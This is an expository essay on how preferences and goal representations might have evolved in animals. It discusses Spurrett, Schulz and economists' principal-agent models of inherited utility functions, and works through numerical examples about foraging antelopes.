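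Such conflicts are unavoidable because animals use the same parts of the body for many purposes. A dog, for example, can't walk and scratch with the same leg at once. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett contrasts real animals with an imaginary "Swiss Army Critter" that has a separate appendage for every task. It would be huge, and most of its parts would be idle most of the time. The physiologist Charles Sherrington observed in 1906 that nervous systems contain "final common paths", where competing demands on the same muscles converge and only one can get through. Spurrett thinks these are natural places for an animal to compare the values of its options.

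Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that preferences enable efficient action selection. An animal assigns an expected value to each available action, given its present needs and what it can detect around it, and tends to choose the action with the highest value. The values have to be on a common scale, because one action may bring food and risk while another brings water and fatigue. A concrete quantity such as calories can't serve as that scale, since an animal is sometimes short of calories, sometimes of water and sometimes of time, so Spurrett uses an abstract quantity, which he calls utility.

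### A duiker with time for one trip

A hypothetical duiker, a small antelope that eats fruit, has time for one trip before dark. At the spring it would get 3 units of water. At the berry patch it would get 2 units of food and, because berries are juicy, 1 unit of water. The risk of death from leopards is 2 per cent at the spring and 1 per cent at the berries. Let death cost 100 points, where a point is some small effect on the number of surviving offspring. If the duiker is very hungry but only slightly thirsty, a unit of food might be worth 4 points and a unit of water 1 point. The two trips are then worth:

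Spring: 3 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = 1

Berries: 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 8

The table adds three situations. Severe thirst raises the value of water to 10 points a unit, starvation does the same for food, and a leopard near the berries raises the risk there to 10 per cent.

| Situation | Spring | Berries | Better trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry, slightly thirsty | 1 | 8 | Berries |
| Very hungry, severely thirsty | 28 | 17 | Spring |
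| Very hungry, slightly thirsty, leopard near berries | 1 | −1 | Spring |
| Starving, slightly thirsty, leopard near berries | 1 | 11 | Berries |

A duiker whose thirst always overrides its hunger goes to the spring in all four cases and is wrong in two, as is one whose hunger always overrides its thirst and who always goes to the berries. A duiker that compares both trips on one scale gets all four right. Spurrett says that fixed hierarchies "leave money on the table", because they put even the smallest amount of one good ahead of any amount of another.

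Better-designed drives do nearly as well. Suppose thirst takes control only when it is severe, hunger is in control the rest of the time, and fear keeps the duiker away from anywhere it has seen a leopard. The duiker now chooses badly only when it is starving, because fear makes it settle for a trip worth 1 point instead of 11. Selection could fix this too, by letting extreme hunger weaken fear. But if the strength of every drive comes to depend on all the others, the duiker is trading off its needs and has something close to a common scale.

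Whether the last improvement is worthwhile depends on how often the situation arises. If the brain tissue and delay involved in using a common scale lose the duiker half a point a day, the scale is worth having only if the duiker is starving with a leopard near the berries more than one day in twenty. If this happens once a year, the drives are better. In a drought that left the duiker severely thirsty every day but never starving, it would always choose correctly even by following the crude rule that thirst comes first.

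A common scale can also mislead an animal that misjudges its options. If the starving duiker estimated the risk at the berries as 25 per cent instead of 10, it would make the same mistake as one ruled by fear. Spurrett accepts that real values are imprecise. Nervous systems often register how far a quantity differs from a shifting baseline rather than its absolute size, so a poor third option can distort the comparison between two good ones.

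Some conflicts are so regular that no comparison is needed. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but while laying their own they release a hormone that stops their mouths from moving. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, points out that this mechanism overrides feeding without representing the eggs as having a low value as food.

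Hierarchies can also simplify more complicated choices. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, a study of simulated agents, argues that keeping every action available at every moment may not be worth the complexity it adds to control. An animal in a foraging state, for example, can ignore actions that belong to fighting or nesting. Spurrett agrees that many animals probably switch between such states, but replies that a foraging animal still has to choose between foods and decide when to stop. The decision to stop depends on more than danger, since very hungry animals often put up with dangers that would drive a well-fed animal away.

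These concessions bring Spurrett closer to Sterelny than their conclusions suggest. He says that if drives represent the strength of different needs, they play much the same role as his preferences. His argument is good against drives with rigid priorities but weaker against drives that vary in strength and can influence one another.

### Whether preferences came before beliefs

Spurrett also proposes that preferences could have evolved before belief-like states, the reverse of Sterelny's order. His main evidence is model-free reinforcement learning, which needs no model of what actions lead to. In one version, temporal difference learning, the system uses the difference between expected and actual reward to adjust its later choices. It can learn to choose very well in some environments without anything Sterelny would count as a belief.

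Something similar seems to happen in real brains. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that certain dopamine neurons responded to unexpected signs that a reward was coming, but not to a reward the animal expected. This pattern fits a signal of prediction error better than a signal of pleasure.

Spurrett admits that computer models can make the problem too easy. A program that learns chess usually receives the exact position of every piece, whereas an animal has to interpret what it sees. One might also object that a system that can tell states of the world apart already has simple beliefs. He replies that this isn't enough, because a belief-like state should be usable after its cue is gone and should be able to serve more than one kind of behaviour.

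This is a convincing case that preferences in Spurrett's sense could have come first, and he claims no more than that. His doubts about the opposite order are less convincing. He says knowledge of the world would be useless without some way of affecting behaviour, but drives could provide one. An animal with only drives can still have belief-like states by Papineau's motive-based test, which doesn't require a common scale.

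The two orders are also compatible because "preference" means something different in each. An animal might first rank actions by value, later acquire detailed knowledge of its surroundings, and only then represent goals that it could reach by unfamiliar means. This sequence would fit both Sterelny's claim that such goals depend on belief-like states and Spurrett's claim that animals can rank actions without them.

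### A ranking is not yet a goal

Spurrett distinguishes an "ultimate" currency, which is a pattern in an animal's choices, from a "proximal" one, which is something in the process that produces those choices. An animal may choose as if it were maximising its number of offspring without having any state that represents that number. Consistent behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that an animal compares values internally.

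Some experiments provide more direct evidence. In 1996, Shizgal and Conover had rats choose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, and found that the rats valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. They argued that orderly choice between such different rewards must depend on a single internal scale. Spurrett thinks "must" is too strong, and claims only that a common scale is a good way to produce such choices. In 1999, Platt and Glimcher recorded from neurons that help direct monkeys' eyes. Before a monkey looked at one of two targets, these neurons' activity varied with how much juice the monkey could expect for each movement. Klein, Deaner and Platt later found that similar neurons also responded to the value of social rewards.

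Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Spurrett*, accepts that options have to compete through some kind of bottleneck, but would rather not argue about whether the competition represents values. He wonders what neurons would buy with a "currency" of reward, and suggests they might buy more connections and so more influence. There may also be no single scale for every choice. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* notes that some models of human decisions don't explain how people combine the demands of several active goals, while in others people trade the goals off through feeling.

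Even if every animal had a common scale, they might not represent their goals explicitly. The duiker could store "berries, 8; spring, 1" for days when it is very hungry and slightly thirsty, and a separate pair of values for each of the other three situations. It could then choose perfectly in all four without any state that stood for food or water. But like the model-free shorebird, it would fail an outcome revaluation test, because the stored 8 wouldn't change when berries eaten elsewhere made the duiker ill.

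A duiker that stored what each trip yields separately from the current worth of food and water would pass the test and would have explicit goal representations. Both animals would use the same common scale, so the scale can't explain the difference between them. A means-end reasoner with several goals would still need some way to choose which to pursue, and Spurrett suggests that animals capable of such reasoning evaluate imagined outcomes with the same sensitivity to reward that they use for real ones. On that view, many of the motivational mechanisms could be older than means-end reasoning, and the ability to predict the results of actions evolved later.

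This does not explain why selection should favour the second duiker if the first already chooses well in familiar situations. In *The benefits of rule following*, Schulz (2013) objects that Sterelny never makes the relative benefits clear, and proposes that explicit goals can spare an animal from storing a separate response for every situation.

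## Schulz: representing goals to save neural resources

An animal that already chooses well in familiar situations could still benefit from using fewer neural resources to do so. In *Efficient Cognition*, Schulz (2018) extended his 2013 proposal about desires into a theory of why some animals stopped relying entirely on reflexes. He thinks mental representations can let an animal store fewer responses, which saves neural tissue and helps the animal adjust more easily when the world changes.

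His standard example of a reflex is an ant that starts cleaning when it smells oleic acid. The ant carries anything with that smell, living or dead, to the refuse pile, according to the University of Kansas' *How a moderate form of evolutionary psychology can clarify the study of decision-making* (2018). The article contrasts the ant with Charlotte Lucas in *Pride and Prejudice*, who makes a detached, deliberate decision about whom to marry.

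Schulz calls the ant's decision reflexive because a perception triggers the behaviour directly. He also counts habits and conditioned responses as reflexive, and even drinking because of thirst, since he treats the detection of internal states as perception. Representational decisions depend on mental states that come after perception. In *Foundations of the Investigation of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz divides these states into cognitive representations, which resemble beliefs and concern the state of the world, and conative representations, which resemble desires and explicitly store a rule about what the animal is to do. An animal can have either kind without the other, since a belief-like state can trigger a fixed response and a rule can apply directly to perceptions.

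### Many signs of the same thing

Belief-like states save resources when many different perceptions should lead to the same response. Schulz (2018), in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, gives the example of getting out of the way of bicycles. Someone who relied on reflexes would need separate ones for the sight of a red bicycle, the sight of a blue one, the sound of a bell and the smell of rubber, all leading to stepping aside. A single state that registers a large object approaching fast would be simpler.

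But grouping perceptions into an intermediate state saves links only if the animal uses that state for several responses or combines it with other states. If ten cues lead to a single response, connecting them directly takes ten links, and connecting them through an intermediate state takes eleven.

Schulz gives a better example in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, in which an ape has to decide whether to join a coalition. The coalition might be attractive because it has five high-ranking members or seven lower-ranking ones, and the offer might be a hand gesture or an eye movement. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 12 ways for a coalition to look attractive and 5 ways to make an offer. A reflexive ape needs 60 links, one for each combination. An ape with one state for "attractive coalition" and another for "offer" needs only 18: 12 to the first state, 5 to the second,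 and one from the pair to joining. If joining becomes dangerous, the reflexive ape has to change all 60 links, while the other ape has to change only one.

Neither ape has to represent a goal. The second ape has a better summary of its circumstances, but its response to that summary could be as fixed as the ant's.

### Working out the response

Desire-like states save resources in a different way. In *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, a chapter of the book, Schulz traces their benefits to patterns in how the animal responds rather than patterns in the states of the world. Situations with nothing obvious in common may still call for responses that follow a single formula. An animal that stores the formula can compute each response instead of storing a list of responses.

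Suppose an antelope's territory has 50 recognisable places, and at different times the antelope wants water, berries, salt or shelter, each available at one of those places. Its situation is where it is standing, and its response is the direction it walks. If it has only drives, it must store a response for every combination of place and need, such as "at the dead tree, when thirsty, go north", which makes 50 × 4 = 200 responses. An antelope that represents goals can instead store 54 facts (the positions of the 50 places and the locations of the four things it wants) and one rule, "go towards the place that has what you want now".

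| | Antelope with stored responses | Antelope with facts and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Items to store | 200 | 55 |
| The water moves to another place | Up to 50 responses to change | 1 fact to change |
| The antelope acquires a fifth goal, such as clay | 50 responses to add | 1 fact to add |
| The antelope discovers a new place | 4 responses to add | 1 fact to add |

With *n* places and *g* goals, the first antelope stores *n* × *g* responses and the second stores *n* + *g* + 1 items. If they only wanted water, the first would need 50 responses and the second 52 items, so the rule would save nothing. With two goals, the first would need 100 responses and the second 53 items. The saving comes from using the same facts for several goals, which also distinguishes Papineau's general knowledge from a collection of dispositions.

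The saving also depends on how regular the territory is. If cliffs and rivers force a detour on 20 of the 200 journeys, the second antelope has to store 20 exceptions, for a total of 75 items. If every journey needs its own detour, it might as well store the 200 responses. An animal with few options also has little to save. The duiker choosing between a spring and a berry patch could handle all four of its situations with eight stored values. Storing the yields, the risks and the current worth of food and water separately would take at least as many entries.

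Schulz's argument also applies to rules that don't refer to a goal. An animal could compute many different escape routes from the rule "run directly away from the loudest noise", but it couldn't use that rule to find food. The antelope's rule can serve any of its goals because it refers to whatever the antelope wants now. Schulz therefore gives a reason to expect explicit goal representations only where an animal can use the same facts to pursue several goals. Elsewhere, a few specialised rules might save as many neural resources.

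Schulz treats the choice between general and specialised rules as a larger version of the choice between representations and reflexes, and he expects it to depend on the same advantages and disadvantages. In *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, he contrasts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who thinks organisms use many specialised rules, with researchers who think they use a few very general ones, such as maximising expected utility. For example, an animal might help others because it has a special rule for helping them, or because it has worked out that helping serves its own interests.

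### When the saving is worth the cost

Schulz accepts that representational decisions tend to be slower and to take more concentration and attention. He expects selection to favour them where an animal can't behave well by relying on just a few perceptions, where it can work out its response fairly easily, and where the environment changes fairly often. Choosing a coalition meets all three conditions. There are many possible offers, the right choice changes with the group's membership, and an ape can often decide without hurrying, by considering little more than its own rank and the coalition's size.

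His conditions also imply where reflexes should survive. An ant that can rely on one smell has little to gain from representing anything. The same is true of an animal whose surroundings don't change for many generations, or one that has to respond before it could work out what to do. This makes the bicycle an awkward example, since a pedestrian who stops to reason about fast-moving objects may get hit.

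The rule's value depends on how often the environment changes. Suppose the antelope's water moves and each outdated response wastes one trip. The antelope with stored responses wastes 50 trips, and the one with a rule wastes one. If working out a route takes the second antelope effort equal to a hundredth of a trip each time, the rule is worth having only if the water moves at least once every 4,900 trips. This calculation leaves out any saving in neural tissue, which would make the rule worthwhile even if the water moved less often.

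Schulz's later book, *It's Only Human*, proposes that people meet the resource demands of difficult thought with "thinking tools" such as writing and the abacus. Morin (2025), in *Armin W. Schulz's It's Only Human*, objects that people invented most of these tools after farming spread, too late to have met those demands during most of human evolution. The objection doesn't affect the argument about other animals, because they would have to save resources within the brain.

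### The same actions or new ones

Papineau emphasises that general knowledge lets an animal do things it otherwise couldn't. Schulz says his own account doesn't need this, because a reflexive animal could make the same choices, only less efficiently. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding questioned this in a comment on Schulz's work, suggesting that an animal can make some decisions only because it can represent its options.

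Schulz partly agreed. If an animal represents A as the cause of both B and C, it may immediately act on A to bring about B, without having to learn by trial that acting on C doesn't work. But he replied that a sophisticated reflexive animal could learn this quickly enough to behave in much the same way. He also allowed that representation might have benefits besides efficiency.

As with Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, this works only if the animal survives its early mistakes. Schulz's account is most useful where an animal can survive its mistakes but has so many responses to learn that relearning them all takes too long.

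### What counts as efficient

In a review of the book, Drayson (2018) questions whether we can compare the two kinds of animal by counting what they store. In one of Schulz's examples, representation reduces 16 dispositions to eight, and he describes both animals as having dispositions to "store and consider". But Drayson points out that a reflexive animal doesn't consider its dispositions. Its reflexes use energy, but it isn't clear how to compare that energy with the resources needed to store, retrieve and manipulate representations. For the same reason, she doubts that a reflexive animal needs concentration or attention to change its behaviour.

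The antelope example has the same problem. A position on a map may take more neural tissue to store than a direction, and applying the rule requires additional machinery. If each of the second antelope's 55 items uses four times the neural resources of a stored response, together they use as much as 220 responses, and the saving disappears. The second antelope would still have fewer items to change when the water moved.

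Drayson also asks whether efficiency should mean performance minus effort or performance divided by effort. The two measures can rank systems differently. A system that achieves 100 units of performance for 20 units of effort has a difference of 80 and a ratio of 5. One that achieves 60 for 10 has a smaller difference, 50, but a higher ratio, 6. Subtraction seems the better measure for natural selection, provided we can express both quantities in terms of surviving offspring, but nobody has measured them that way for the animals Schulz discusses.

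Schulz's evidence that simpler decision-making saves neural tissue is indirect. As children and adolescents mature, their brains lose unnecessary connections while their thinking becomes more sophisticated. Drayson replies that losing connections makes a brain more efficient only if the energy saved outweighs any loss of performance or speed. The evidence is also only a correlation and concerns development within one species. Even a real saving might not help the animal. Schulz suggests it could use the energy to grow a larger body, but a larger body is an advantage only if there is enough food to sustain it.

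These objections weaken the claim about neural tissue more than the claim about adjustment. Changing one fact can be quicker than relearning 50 responses, however much energy a synapse uses.

### Complexity without a pattern

Schulz acknowledges that the environments he thinks favour representing goals are much the same as those in Sterelny's and Millikan's accounts. Spurrett presents his own argument about efficient action selection as an application of the environmental complexity thesis, Godfrey-Smith's view that cognition evolved to deal with complexity in the environment. Schulz's account could therefore be read as merely describing the same pressure in terms of storage.

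However, Spurrett's efficiency comes from choosing better actions, while Schulz's comes from producing the same actions with fewer neural resources. A complex environment creates the long list of responses, but a rule can shorten the list only if it has a pattern. A rule saves less in a territory where every journey needs its own detour than in a simpler one where the antelope can walk in a straight line. Efficiency can therefore be a separate benefit, although an animal in a simple environment would gain little from it.

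In another comment on Schulz's work, Bill Skaggs suggested that the earliest representations were circadian rhythms, in which the levels of certain molecules track the time of day. They are useful because they are more reliable than light, which passing conditions can block. Schulz replied that an organism that uses light as evidence for an internal state representing day or night would be a good example of representation, while one that reacts to an internal clock would be reflexive. Schulz's reply classifies the two cases, but even in the first, the benefit would be reliability rather than a shorter list of responses.

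### Saving without representing

The antelope has an option that takes fewer neural resources than either a table or a map. If it could smell water from anywhere in its territory, it would need only one response to thirst, which is to follow the smell. With similar cues for berries, salt and shelter, four responses would replace all 200, and the antelope could still find water that had moved.

Drayson describes a real case in which the body does this kind of work. The placement of a female cricket's hearing organs produces patterns that steer her towards a chirping male without any internal representation of where he is, although locating him seems to require calculation. Supporters of embodied cognition, who emphasise the body's part in producing intelligent behaviour, expect many such shortcuts to have evolved.

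Schulz answers the related argument that, because representation uses resources, evolution should favour animals that rely partly on their environment instead. He replies that this ignores the benefits of representation, and that animals can also use the environment to reduce the resources representation requires. An animal can leave an intermediate result in its surroundings, or share a problem with others that each solve a part of it. Drayson thinks Schulz is answering the wrong argument. His reply shows that representations can work together with outside aids, but not that an animal needs representations when its body can solve the problem without them.

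Shortcuts like the cricket's are a serious alternative to belief-like states that only group cues. They are less likely to replace explicit goals, because each usually serves one purpose. The cricket's hearing organs, for example, can't guide her to water. An animal that relies on shortcuts needs a suitable cue for every goal, and some goals, such as an empty den on the far side of a hill, may give off no cue.

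### Testing the account

Schulz thinks evolutionary psychology should aim for evidence that favours one hypothesis over another, not for proof. Drayson notes that Schulz's evidence leaves out heritability, which any adaptation requires, and that a general ability such as decision-making has no characteristic behaviour from which to infer its function. Morin similarly argues that Schulz's later book makes no clear, refutable predictions that comparative psychologists could test.

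The rat experiments provide a little support for Schulz's account. Rats seem most prone to habits when they have one action and one reward, as it would predict, because a rule saves nothing when there is only one goal. But storage can't be much of a burden in experiments with so few responses, and the need to choose between outcomes explains the pattern more simply.

Simulated evolution could test whether explicit goals evolve because they save neural resources or because they allow faster adjustment. Researchers could let simulated animals evolve in two worlds with the same number of situations and goals. The right responses would follow from a map in one world and be random in the other. The researchers could also vary how often the goals moved and how much energy each neural connection used. If explicit goals evolved in the mapped world only when connections used a lot of energy, that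 would support Schulz's claim about neural savings. If they evolved there even when connections used no energy, but only when the goals moved often, the advantage would be faster adjustment.

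## The economists' model: inherited goals, individual choice of means

Schulz's antelope walks towards whatever it wants now, but his account doesn't explain why it wants water and berries. Economists have tried to explain why animals inherit some of their wants yet decide for themselves how to satisfy them. In their models, an individual has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The economists are mostly interested in humans and their ancestors, but the argument applies to any animal whose surroundings change too fast for natural selection to keep up.

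### Selection as an employer

The owner of a firm usually knows less about its daily business than the manager does. The owner can offer a contract that makes the manager better off when the firm does well, instead of dictating every decision. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owner as the principal and the manager as the agent. In 1994, the game theorist Ken Binmore compared natural selection to the principal and the individual to the agent. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) use the comparison to explain why animals have utility functions at all.

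Inherited tastes and individual observation provide different information. Over many generations, animals with a taste for a balanced diet left more descendants, so inherited tastes reflect effects of diet that no individual could discover in one lifetime. But selection works too slowly to produce a response to this year's berry crop or to a fox that has just moved into the wood, both of which the individual can observe. An animal that inherits its wants and chooses its own means can use both kinds of information.

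Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that, unlike an employer, the principal in this model (evolution) can shape what the agent wants but can't pass on its information directly. For example, an animal may inherit a taste for fat without inheriting any knowledge of what fat does for it.

### Old foods in new places

In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each. Each attempt yields a unit of food with a probability that depends on the food and the place. Attempts are so frequent that luck averages out, and food *i* arrives at the rate πᵢpᵢ, where πᵢ is the share of time the animal spends on that food and pᵢ is the probability of success at the chosen place. The animal's rate of reproduction, *f*(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …), rises with each of these rates.

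Suppose an animal eats fruit and eggs, and its rate of reproduction is the square root of its rate of getting fruit plus the square root of its rate of getting eggs. The square roots make a mixed diet better than a diet of one food. A flood then changes the probability of finding each food in the valley and on the ridge.

| | Fruit, valley | Fruit, ridge | Eggs, valley | Eggs, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
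| Before the flood | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After the flood | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

If the conditions in the first row had held for thousands of generations, selection could have fixed the animals' behavior completely. The best plan is to spend two-thirds of the time looking for fruit in the valley and one-third looking for eggs on the ridge, which gives a reproductive rate of √0.4 + √0.1, or about 0.95. Animals that inherited this plan would not need a utility function.

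After the flood, the same plan gives only √0.1 + √0.05, or about 0.54. Suppose an animal instead inherits *f* as its utility function, is motivated to maximise it, and can observe the new probabilities. It will look for fruit on the ridge and eggs in the valley, which raises its rate to 0.89 even if it divides its time as before. If it also switches to spending two-thirds of its time on eggs, it gets back to 0.95. It has changed where it looks and how it divides its time, but still wants the same things.

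Robson and Robalino assume that the individual already knows the local probabilities, but a real animal has to learn them. If learning takes a tenth of its life, and the animal does no better than 0.54 until it has finished, it will average about 0.91 over its lifetime, whether or not there has been a flood. The inherited plan does better unless conditions differ from the ancestral ones in more than one lifetime in ten.

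### Choosing between two gambles

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) added learning to the problem. In his model, an animal repeatedly chooses between two gambles without knowing the odds of either, a problem economists call a two-armed bandit. Each gamble yields varying amounts of food, and each amount of food leads to a certain expected number of offspring. Robson proved that if the animal's utility for food matches this expected number, it can reach the evolutionary optimum with a simple rule of thumb, whatever the odds are.

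The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen describes the rule in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*: the animal alternates between the gambles and keeps a running total of the difference in utility. Once one gamble is far enough ahead, the animal chooses it from then on, without ever having to estimate a probability.

Suppose one bush always gives 4 berries and another gives 0 or 9 with equal probability, and expected offspring rise with the square root of the number of berries. The second bush gives more berries on average, 4.5, but the first gives more utility, 2 compared with 1.5. An animal that counts berries will tend to settle on the wrong bush. One that counts utility, and stops experimenting when one bush leads by 5, will settle on the wrong bush about 8 per cent of the time. If it waits for a lead of 10, it will be wrong less than 1 per cent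 of the time but must experiment for about twice as long.

Some birds come close to the best possible performance on such problems. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown probabilities of success. The birds gave up some food early to find out which source was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

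### Why animals want food and not simply offspring

Food matters in evolution only because it helps animals survive and reproduce. But Robson and Robalino argue that an animal that wanted only offspring could not learn by trial and error which way of living produced the most, because it would have too few offspring to learn from.

In their example, option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B produces one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. A is therefore better, averaging 5/3 offspring to B's 4/3. An animal that doesn't know this tries each option once, picks the one that produced more, and chooses at random if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and B with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The other 4/9 of cases are ties, half of which lead to B. The animal therefore commits to the wrong option with probability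 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3.

These experimenters average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring, compared with 5/3, or 15/9, for animals born preferring A. This small difference would halve the number of experimenters relative to the others about every ten generations. More trials would help, but even after 16 trials of each option an animal would still choose wrongly about 3 per cent of the time, and few mammals raise the 32 litters those trials would require.

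An inherited liking for A, or for some food that A provides, in effect pools the experience of many ancestors. Robson compares this to the chess program Deep Blue, which couldn't search to the end of a game, so it scored the remaining pieces and their positions. A programmer could work out such scores by analysing many complete games to see how much each feature adds to the chance of winning. A good meal helps an animal reproduce in roughly the way that capturing a rook helps a player win.

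Inherited goals can stop promoting reproduction when circumstances change. Rayo and Robson point to the modern fall in fertility as incomes rose, and say that people now readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things.

The small-sample argument explains why an animal shouldn't learn what to do by counting its own young, but not why an animal that can reason about causes needs to like food. Such an animal could want only offspring and eat because it understood that eating would help it have them.

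### A liking for the act itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that this animal would need no other wants if it always drew the right conclusions from its information. It would still make mistakes when its information was poor, but other wants wouldn't reduce those mistakes. They also model what changes when the animal sometimes draws the wrong conclusions.

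An animal can accept an option, such as eating food that a rival is guarding, or reject it. It succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce. The probability of success is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, so the true advantage of accepting is Δ = *p* − *q*. The animal sees only imperfect signs of *p* and *q*, and uses them to form an estimate, δ, of the advantage. It gets a utility of 1 from success and 0 from failure, plus an inherited utility *y* from the act of accepting. Pleasure in eating would make *y* positive, and disgust would make it negative.

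The expected utility of accepting is *y* plus the animal's estimate of *p*, and the expected utility of rejecting is its estimate of *q*. The animal therefore accepts when

*y* + δ > 0,

which means when δ is greater than −*y*. Now suppose a mutation raises *y* slightly. The only decisions that change are those where δ was just below −*y*, so that the animal would narrowly have rejected the option. If accepting is truly better in those cases, on average, the mutation raises the animal's chance of success and will spread. If accepting is truly worse, a mutation that lowers *y* will spread instead. As long as the true advantage tends to rise with the animal's estimate, the best *y* is the one for which

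E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The expression on the left is the average true advantage of accepting when the animal is indifferent. For *y* = 0 to be best, the two options must be equally good, on average, whenever the animal estimates that they are. This is always true if the animal interprets its information correctly. If it doesn't, its errors might still cancel out when it is indifferent, but Samuelson and Swinkels prove that such cases are exceptional.

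Selection can favour making an animal keener on food even if it already overrates food on average. Suppose the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. This is zero when δ is −0.2, so the best *y* is 0.2. If *y* were zero, an animal that estimates a disadvantage of 0.1 would reject the food, although the true advantage in such cases averages 0.05. The animal also overestimates good opportunities, since the true advantage averages only 0.4 when its estimate is 0.6. If most of its opportunities are good, it overrates food on average, but its errors about good opportunities do no harm because it would accept those anyway.

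If the animal's estimates were less informative, and the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best *y* would be 1, which is enough to outweigh almost any estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds, since we are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

In another of their examples, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The value of *q* is always 1/3, but the animal sees only a random signal of it. The best *y* is 1/3. Without this liking, the animal succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and with it about 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew *q* would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the inherited liking makes up a little under half of what the animal loses through bad information.

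Samuelson and Swinkels assume that selection can't tailor the animal's inferences to every source of information, and that the animal has to interpret all signs by a single rule. If selection could tailor them, better beliefs would seem a more direct remedy, and a desire for success would be enough. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but think that any animal's inferences must be crude compared with the variety of situations it meets. A taste for carrots can spread by selection no matter how complicated the benefits of carrots are. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does for the body, selection would have to search through vastly more possible designs.

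An animal therefore needs to like an act for its own sake only to the extent that it misjudges the act's results. Samuelson and Swinkels say that an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. As an animal's general knowledge improves, selection should be able to leave more of the choice of means to the animal and make it want fewer, more distant outcomes.

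The best liking for a food can also depend on whether the food is already there. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak within reach to one that a person would have to hunt for. A hunter's signs of danger may be fairly reliable, but a belief that food is too plentiful to bother eating is less reliable, because famine can follow many good years. Suppose the best *y* is 0.1 for the hunt and 0.4 for the steak within reach. A single liking for steak can't match both values, but a liking of 0.1 plus a displeasure of 0.3 at leaving a visible steak uneaten can. Someone built this way could plan a hunt calmly and still find it hard to walk away from food. On this view, temptation lets people rely on their own judgement more in choosing means than in deciding whether to take what is in front of them.

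### Weighing ancestral against personal experience

Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the individual reasons badly. In their model, the individual draws the right conclusions from what it observes but lacks the information that selection has accumulated. They prove that, under certain conditions, a utility function that combines the number of offspring with a direct preference among actions will lead the individual to the choice it would make with both sets of information.

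Suppose an animal is deciding how much food to store, and its expected offspring fall with the square of its error. Ancestral experience suggests 10 units, while this autumn's signs suggest 4. If the ancestral information is three times as precise, the best amount is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. An animal that wanted only offspring would store 4, because it has only its own information. To make it store 8.5, selection has to add a dislike of departing from 10, with three times the weight of its concern for offspring. If its own information were three times as precise as the ancestral information, the right weight would be a third, and it would store 5.5.

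Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker crossing Baffin Island, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many of them. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so a strong inherited fear does little harm. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so selection favors leaving that decision to the individual.

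Other designs would lead to the same choices. An animal could inherit all its ancestors' information and want only offspring, or it could inherit a complete list of what to do in every circumstance. Rayo and Robson reject the first design as unrealistic, since nobody is born knowing how the match between her immune system and her mate's will affect their children. They suspect that a complete list would be less efficient than inference, but they call this argument speculative and allow that the design humans have may be a historical accident. Their theorem shows that inherited wants can work perfectly well, but not that selection should favour them over inherited instructions.

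Robson's argument, much like Schulz's, is about storage. With *N* possible meals, an animal that inherited the better choice from each pair would need *N*(*N* − 1)/2 instructions. An animal that inherited a utility for each meal would need only *N* numbers and a mechanism for comparing them. For 50 meals, that is 1,225 instructions or 50 numbers. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* extends this kind of argument to social behaviour, proposing that separate heuristics for each new interaction may add so much complexity that selection favours individuals who consistently maximise one utility function.

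### How often new situations arrive

The amount of novelty matters in all these models. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2016) asked what amount of novelty favours an ability to learn what others want. Their case is social, but it resembles means-end reasoning because someone who knows another individual's preferences can use that knowledge in many situations.

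When two groups of vervet monkeys fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone scatters. The caller may understand that the others want to avoid leopards. Or it may once have made the call by accident during a fight, found that this worked, and done it again.

Robalino and Robson (2014) set out the full model in a draft of the paper. In its simplest version, one player picks one of two branches, and another player then picks one of the two outcomes on that branch. The four outcomes come at random from a stock that keeps growing. Naive players have to learn separately what to do in each combination of outcomes. Sophisticated players record which of two outcomes the other player prefers, and use this to predict that player's choice in any combination.

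Adding one outcome to a stock of 100 creates 100 new pairs to learn about but more than four million new games. If 10,000 rounds pass before the next outcome arrives, a sophisticated player can learn most of the other player's preferences, but a naive player will meet at most 0.25% of the new games.

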